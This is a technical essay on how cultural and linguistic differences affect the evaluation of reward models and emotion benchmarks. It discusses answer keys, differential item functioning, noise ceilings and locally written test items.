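*M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages on chat, safety and reasoning. It found that their performance differed significantly between English and other languages, and that they did better where translations were good and language resources were plentiful. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models outperform those tested in *M-RewardBench*.

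A high score on this test doesn't rule out the problem with concepts. The test translates each question and its two answers but keeps the same preferred answer in every language. That makes sense for a mathematics problem, but for a request for personal advice, a reward model would get full marks by applying the English benchmark's preferences everywhere. Accounts of the translation also conflict. *mR3* (2025) describes machine translation filtered by people, while *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes professional human translation. If machine translation introduced errors, some low scores could come from those errors rather than from the reward models.

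*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* compares the scores that evaluators, including four reward models, give to the same answers in 23 languages. As with people's rating habits, a uniform shift in scores, such as two extra points for every answer in Swahili, does not change the preferences between those answers. The shift could still cause problems if developers used the same pass mark for every language.

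Tests designed around culture are more relevant. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) covers ten cultures and four domains, and finds that reward models rely on superficial features of an answer. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farewell party at a German workplace, where the custom is to open a gift on receiving it. General reward models preferred a polite answer that broke this custom by advising the recipient to thank everyone warmly and open the gift later in private.

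The team trained reward models on scenarios from 19 cultures and compared them with seven general ones. The team used each model to pick the best of 16 answers to a question. The table gives the average quality of the chosen answers on the team's own test, NormCompass, and on a second test, CultureForest.

| How the answer was chosen | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 |
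| Best general reward model on each test | 3.83 | 56.2 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |

On CultureForest, all seven general reward models, including one with 70 billion parameters, did slightly worse than random choice. The failure mostly concerns customs, though. Germans and Indonesians may have the same concept of politeness and still follow different rules about opening presents. So the result shows that a general reward model can misjudge behaviour in another culture, but not that differences in concept structure cause the mistake.

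### When the judge shares the error

A test can also miss the problem because the judge has the same concepts as the reward model. Suppose a reward model is wrong by Beijing standards on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Human judges from Beijing would give it 80%. A judge model that learned from the same annotators and is wrong on the same 20 questions would give it 100%. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the judge model would share those errors too.

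A judge that was wrong on 20 different questions would agree with the reward model on only 60. That figure is also inaccurate, but the evaluator would at least see from it that something was wrong.

The CRISP experiment has a version of this problem. The same automatic evaluator, a GPT model, scored the answers used to train the reward model and then scored the reward model's choices on NormCompass. Any error it made about German manners would therefore count as success in both training and testing. The evaluator agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another (0.732 against 0.700, where 1 is perfect), but this rules out a shared cultural error only if the annotators know the cultures in question. CultureForest uses a separate scoring procedure, so the improvement there is better evidence, although two of the CRISP researchers also helped create that test.

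Zhang and colleagues also used one GPT-4o judge both to label preferences and to evaluate the models trained on them. They chose this setup to test whether varied candidate answers make a preference easier to learn. The judge's concept of "traditional" matters less for that test because it stays the same throughout the comparison. It would matter a great deal if someone used the results to claim that a model now reflects traditional values as people in Brazil or India understand them.

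Choosing a different reward model as the judge may not solve the problem. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with the opinions of different social groups and found that the models tended to favour the same groups, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Two models from different companies can therefore share a bias. People from the population in question are a more independent check, as long as they don't just confirm a label the model has already suggested.

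### Telling the model whose concepts to use

One reply to these worries is that large models are trained on text from many populations and can use whichever concepts a developer or user specifies. In the spitting example, the system would learn both sets of weights and use the set that matched the people it was serving.

Zhang and colleagues provide some of the best support for this view. When they asked a model for four responses that "represent diverse values", the share of candidate sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value. Models trained on these more varied candidates also learned the requested values much better. They beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, while models trained on ordinary candidates won roughly half. Zhang and colleagues conclude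 that the models had already learned about these values but that their default responses didn't reflect them.

That conclusion seems right for broad values, but extending a reward requires more detailed knowledge. A model can write a religious message of condolence because it knows the message should mention faith. To judge spitting as people in Beijing would, it needs to know how similar they consider spitting to many other acts. The increase from 15% to 60% also depends partly on GPT-4o's own concepts, because GPT-4o decided which answers counted as traditional.

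Naming the population doesn't always work either. The general reward models chose the wrong advice about the gift even though the scenario was set in Germany. GPT-4 gave "guilt" as the reaction to an unpaid tip whichever of six countries it was told it lived in. Some newer models do represent emotions slightly differently in different languages, but a model can encode a difference without using it in its answers.

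The CRISP reward models did better after training on cultural examples, despite being much smaller than some of their rivals, so the German case doesn't show that the information was missing. Developers may be able to correct many of these errors with suitable data, but they would still have to decide whose judgements to use within a country. Zhang and colleagues found people with traditional and secular preferences in all five countries, so telling a model that its user is Indian wouldn't be enough to predict which kind of reply to a bereavement that person wants.

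## How large a difference must be to change a verdict, and how to test for it

Suppose two models take a 1,000-item emotion test. Two populations agree on the correct label for 850 items and disagree on the other 150, so each has its own answer key. Each model takes the test once, and an evaluator marks the same answers with both keys.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 850 shared items | 680 | 670 |
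| Correct on the other 150, first key | 120 | 90 |
| Correct on the other 150, second key | 10 | 45 |
| Total, first key | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Total, second key | 69.0% | 71.5% |

Model A leads model B by 4 points with the first population's answer key and trails by 2.5 with the second's, though neither model has changed an answer. A had matched the first population closely on the disputed items, so it lost 110 correct answers when the key changed. B lost only 45, partly because the second population accepts more of the answers that B got wrong under the first key.

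### When a lead is safe

The share of items whose label changes is *d*, here 0.15. Items whose label stays the same count equally under both keys, so only the disputed items can change A's lead over B. In the most extreme case, A is right and B is wrong on all the disputed items under the first key, and the reverse is true under the second, so their contribution to A's lead goes from +*d* to −*d*. The lead can therefore shrink by at most 2*d*, and a lead greater than that cannot be reversed by the change of key.

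In the example, the lead could have moved by at most 30 points, and it actually moved by 6.5. But a lead of 4 points, which is about the size of many published leads, is guaranteed to survive only if fewer than 2% of the labels change.

The limit is lower if the models often agree, because changing the key for an item they answer identically changes both scores equally. If A and B gave different answers to only 40 of the 150 disputed items, the difference between their scores could change by at most 8 points. An evaluator can count the items on which the models disagree without knowing which label the second population prefers.

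For a pass mark, the limit is *d* rather than 2*d*, because only one model's score changes. When *d* is 0.15, a model that scores 80% would still pass if the mark were 60%, but it could fail if the mark were 70%, as A does under the second key.

These limits assume that each item has one correct label and that the models' answers stay fixed. If the models answer again in another language, their scores on the shared items can also change. This may have happened on CEDAR, where Dai and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-4o swapped places between English and Japanese.

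Evaluators can estimate *d* from a sample of the test's items. If people in the second population relabel 100 randomly chosen items and 15 labels change, *d* is probably between 9% and 23%. A new group from the first population should relabel the same items. If six labels change in that group, part of the 15 is ordinary instability rather than a difference between populations. The formula should still use all 15, because a change caused by instability can reverse a ranking as easily as one caused by culture.

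### Why a low agreement index doesn't give *d*

Although the language families in the 2019 colexification study had an average adjusted Rand index of only 0.09 for emotion, *d* may not be very large. The index gives equal weight to every pair of concepts on a list, whereas a test consists of situations that someone chose, and most of them may be clear cases.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 items are clear cases, such as a narrow escape from a fire, and 1% of their labels change in the second population. The other 100 are borderline cases of grief, regret and anxiety, and 40% of their labels change. Then *d* is (9 + 40)/1,000, or 4.9%. A test of only the borderline cases would have a *d* of 40%, even though the two populations and the index are the same.

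A difference in grouping does not always change a label. Persian and Dargwa speakers might group grief with different emotions and still both choose "grief" for a man at his brother's funeral. Conversely, two populations with identical emotion concepts can disagree about whether someone should feel guilty for not tipping. The only way to find *d* for a particular test is to have people label its items.

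### Items that behave differently across groups

Evaluators with only one answer key can still look for suspect items by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), a method from educational testing. An item shows DIF if people of equal ability in two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A raw gap between the groups doesn't establish DIF, because one group may be better at the whole test.

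The Mantel–Haenszel procedure deals with this by comparing people who have similar total scores. *Are There Gender Differences in Emotion Comprehension?* uses it to compare girls and boys on a test of emotion comprehension. Within each band of total scores, the researcher compares the odds of a correct answer in the two groups, and then combines the bands into one odds ratio. These are invented results for a single item:

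| Total score | First population, right / wrong | Second population, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 / 40 | 30 / 70 |
| High | 90 / 10 | 70 / 30 |

Among low scorers, the odds are 1.5 in the first population and 0.43 in the second, a ratio of 3.5. Among high scorers the ratio is 3.9, and the combined ratio is 3.6. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Researchers often multiply the natural logarithm of the ratio by 2.35 to get an effect size, which is about 3.0 here. *Measurement invariance of the parent-reported Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire in autistic adolescents* treats sizes below 1 as negligible and sizes of 1.5 or more as large.

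The procedure works only if some items are comparable across the two populations. If the key favours the first population on every item, total scores understate the ability of people in the second. The procedure then matches them with less able people in the first population, and every item can look fair. Evaluators therefore need anchor items, which are items they have independent reasons to think work the same way in both groups. For an emotion test, these could be situations that people in both populations describe alike in their own words.

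Detecting DIF also doesn't identify its cause. People in the second population may group the emotions differently, but they may instead have read a poor translation or not know the custom in the story.

Studies of people vary widely in how much DIF they find. Delgado, Burin and Prieto (2018), in *Testing the generalized validity of the Emotion Knowledge test scores*, compared 200 people in Spain with 200 in Argentina and found few significant differences between items. The two countries share a language, so differences were less likely. *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life* compared the United Kingdom, Russia, Zimbabwe and India, and 30 of its 40 items showed DIF between at least two of them. That is a large share, even though four countries make six pairs and each item therefore had six chances to show a difference. On "How much do you value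 yourself?", Zimbabwe differed from each of the other three countries.

A reliable test requires asking people. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to predict differential item functioning (DIF) from the wording of exam questions, and the accuracy ranged from low to moderately high depending on the group.

### Language models as test takers

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI benchmarks, with models in place of people. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated versions of MGSM, a set of arithmetic problems, and Global MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors. They measured how much harder or easier each remaining item was in translation than in English, after allowing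 for the overall difficulty of the language.

On average, 48.3% of MGSM items and 31.8% of Global MMLU items showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). Across both tests, the chance of answering those items correctly shifted by roughly 38 percentage points.

The arithmetic result shows that DIF does not always reflect a cultural difference. A sum has the same answer in Telugu and in English, so the shifts must come from the translations or from the models' uneven command of the languages. The rate on MGSM was highest for Swahili and Telugu, at 63%. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle both languages better. Even with better models, this method would measure how models handle an item in two languages, not whether two human populations understand it differently.

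Matching models by total score is also questionable. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a benchmark may not measure the same thing in every model, because developers fine-tune models to different degrees on different data. Two models with the same score may have reached it by different means. Also, an item that becomes equally harder for all models can show strong DIF without changing their ranking.

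A simpler check is to measure how far scores move when the population and language stay the same. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) did this for stereotype scores, which measure how strongly a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. It tested ten models on about 360 items in English, in reworded English and in seven other languages. Rewording the English typically moved a model's average by 0.008. Translation lowered the average by 0.007 in Spanish, no more than rewording did, and by 0.030 in Hindi.

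Kumar also added artificial shifts to the data to see how often the test would detect them. It found a shift of 0.04 in 70% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. Detecting the smaller shift reliably would take about 850 items. So if a small test finds no difference between two languages, it may just have too few items to detect one.

The averages also hid changes in individual items. An item's original English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. An emotion evaluator could run the same kind of control by rewording the items for the first population, collecting new labels and counting how often the models switch rank. A reversal between populations is little evidence of a cultural difference if rewording produces reversals just as often.

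### How much agreement to ask of a model

People within one population also disagree, which limits how well any model can match them. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, defines this ceiling exactly for a model that must predict the label of one randomly chosen annotator. Such a model does best by always choosing the most common label, so the ceiling for an item is that label's share of the answers. The ceiling for a test is the average over its items.

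If 60% of people label a message "grief" and 40% label it "regret", a model's label can match at most 60% of theirs. Two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that answers "grief" therefore agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, but this doesn't show that it is better than they are at identifying grief.

Estimating the ceiling takes more annotators per item than most datasets have. GoEmotions, a widely used English dataset, averages 3.4. If 70% of people would choose "anger" for a comment, three annotators will all choose it about a third of the time, which hides the disagreement. With the labels grouped into seven categories, Inoshita's estimates of the ceiling ranged from 61% to 74%, depending on the statistical method. The classifier under test scored 61%, so it could have been at the ceiling or as much as 13 points below it.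 Inoshita cautiously concludes that at least about a third of its errors were unavoidable.

A ceiling applies only to the population, instructions and label set that produced it, so comparing raw scores between populations can be misleading. Suppose a model scores 70% in one population, where the ceiling is 75%, and 60% in another, where the ceiling is 62%. The model is closer to the best possible score in the second population, even though its raw score is lower there.

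Unequal ceilings may explain part of the English advantage on CEDAR, where nearly all the models scored highest in English. When Dai and colleagues had two more native speakers per language label a sample of the text items, the average agreement (F1) was 0.81 in English and 0.65 in Hindi. But agreement in Swahili was also 0.81, and most models did much worse in Swahili than in English, so unequal ceilings can't explain the whole advantage.

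Researchers often measure agreement on ratings by splitting the raters into two halves and correlating the halves' averages. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) did this for feelings about images and found the lowest agreement for arousal, with a correlation of 0.69 in one collection. It treats that figure as the highest correlation any model could achieve. This limit is too low, because a model that predicted the true averages would match the full panel better than one noisy half matches the other. By the usual psychometric formulas, a correlation of 0.69 between halves implies a ceiling of about 0.90. The best model reached only 56% to 68% of the paper's limits for arousal, so correcting them makes its shortfall larger.

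The ceiling should also come from the people a system will serve. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, built a program that predicts how safe a street feels and compared its predictions with ratings by people in two places in northern England. Disagreement among the raters set a ceiling of 0.737 on the correlation, and the program reached 0.262. A version that did 44% better on an existing benchmark predicted the local raters' scores no better.

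### What the remedies cost

Separate answer keys address the problem most directly because they show whether the verdict changes, but they are expensive. Dai and colleagues needed about 55,000 judgements for CEDAR, which has 10,962 items and at least five annotators for each. Separate keys can also produce different verdicts, and someone must then decide which population's verdict applies to a given product.

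Evaluators can also keep the full distribution of labels instead of a majority vote, and score a model by how much its distribution of answers overlaps with the population's. In the earlier example of the unpaid tip, where 60% of one population and 40% of another would feel guilty, a model that answers "guilty" 60% of the time would score 1.0 against the first population and 0.8 against the second.

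*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) gives a good reason to keep disagreement in the data. Annotators from five Arab regions rated the cultural appropriateness of behaviour from 1 to 5. All of the 50 most disputed cases received both a 1 and a 5, and in almost all of them both annotators gave coherent reasons. A single correct answer would have arbitrarily made one of them wrong. The drawback is that distributions require many annotators. Estimating a share near 60% to within ten points takes about 92 per item, so five are far too few.

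Neither remedy helps if the label set leaves out the word people would have used. Evaluators can find such words by collecting free responses in each population before choosing the labels. But whoever then decides which answers mean the same thing can shape the list with their own concepts. Speakers of each language should therefore sort the answers independently, which adds time and expense.

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of other people that respondents rate along with themselves, to correct for rating habits. Suppose one person rates her own sadness at 4 and two fictional mourners at 3 and 5, while another rates himself at 3 and the same mourners at 2 and 4. Both place themselves between the mourners, so the gap in their own ratings probably reflects how they use the scale. Vignettes make a questionnaire longer, and they work only if everyone understands the mourners in the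 same way. If one population sees a mourner as regretful rather than sad, that mourner is no longer a shared reference point for sadness. Vignettes can correct a difference in level, but they don't show which emotions people group together.

### Items written locally

Translated items keep the situations their original authors chose, while local authors can choose different ones. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for knowledge questions by ranking 29 models on machine-translated MMLU questions and on tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian.

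Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.89 for a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams, but 0.51 for a set of questions about Swedish people and events. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so roughly 22 pairs changed order in the first case and 100 in the second. The second set was also the only one without multiple-choice options, which may explain part of the difference.

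The amount of local content was a poor predictor of how much the rankings changed. About 95% of the Danish citizenship test depended on cultural knowledge, nearly as much as the questions about Sweden, yet the ranking stayed similar (tau = 0.82), possibly because models that know more about the world in general also know more about Denmark. For emotion tests, too, a label such as "culturally sensitive" shouldn't replace checking whether the ranking changes.

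Local items make scores harder to compare across populations. If a model gets 75% on a Danish test and 65% on an Estonian one, the Estonian questions may just be harder, and the two tests share no items that could serve as anchors. A test with a shared core and a local section would make the scores partly comparable, but evaluators would still need to check the shared items in both populations.

### Removing the items that differ

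The easiest remedy is to drop the disputed items, but this can hide the effect the evaluator is looking for. Without the 150 disputed items in the opening example, A scores 80.0% and B 78.8% with either key. A then appears slightly better for everyone, though it is worse for the second population on the full test.

*MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, excluded every item that GPT-4o flagged as culturally sensitive, although human experts had flagged far fewer. *Global MMLU* (2024) instead keeps culturally sensitive questions and recommends scoring them separately from the rest, because model rankings differ between the two sets. The difference in rankings may be small. On the translated questions that Thellmann and colleagues used, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.91 to 0.94, so about 12 to 18 of the 406 pairs of models changed order. Those pairs could still include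 the two models a developer is choosing between.

Removing terms before a comparison can discard differences in how cultures group them. In *Cultural fit in emotion versus language*, Şencan, Mesquita and Hoemann (2025) asked 100 Dutch-speaking Belgians and 101 recent Turkish migrants to Belgium to recall four emotional events and rate how strongly they had felt various emotions. Before comparing the groups, the researchers checked whether 18 emotion terms formed the same clusters in both. "Frustrated" and "calm" belonged to different clusters in the two groups. "Surprised" clustered with unpleasant emotions such as anger, which the researchers hadn't expected from earlier work. They dropped all three terms and compared the groups on the other 15.

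Dropping the terms made sense for measuring how closely each person's feelings matched the average pattern in each group. People's match with one group's pattern then correlated at 0.76 to 0.99 with their match with the other's, so the ratings barely distinguished the two cultures. Şencan and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the terms may have understated the real differences. For studying concept structure, "frustrated" and "calm" would have been the most interesting terms on the list, although a second sample would have to confirm that they really behave differently.

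The same participants also described the events in interviews, and their word choice separated the groups more clearly than their ratings did. No one had removed word categories for differing between cultures. But the analysis counted pronouns and many other kinds of words besides emotional ones, so it may have detected general habits of speech rather than different emotion concepts.

Removing "frustrated" from an emotion evaluation for the same reason would make its comparison of Belgian and Turkish users easier to defend. But a model that misinterpreted the word in one of the two languages would then lose no marks for the error.
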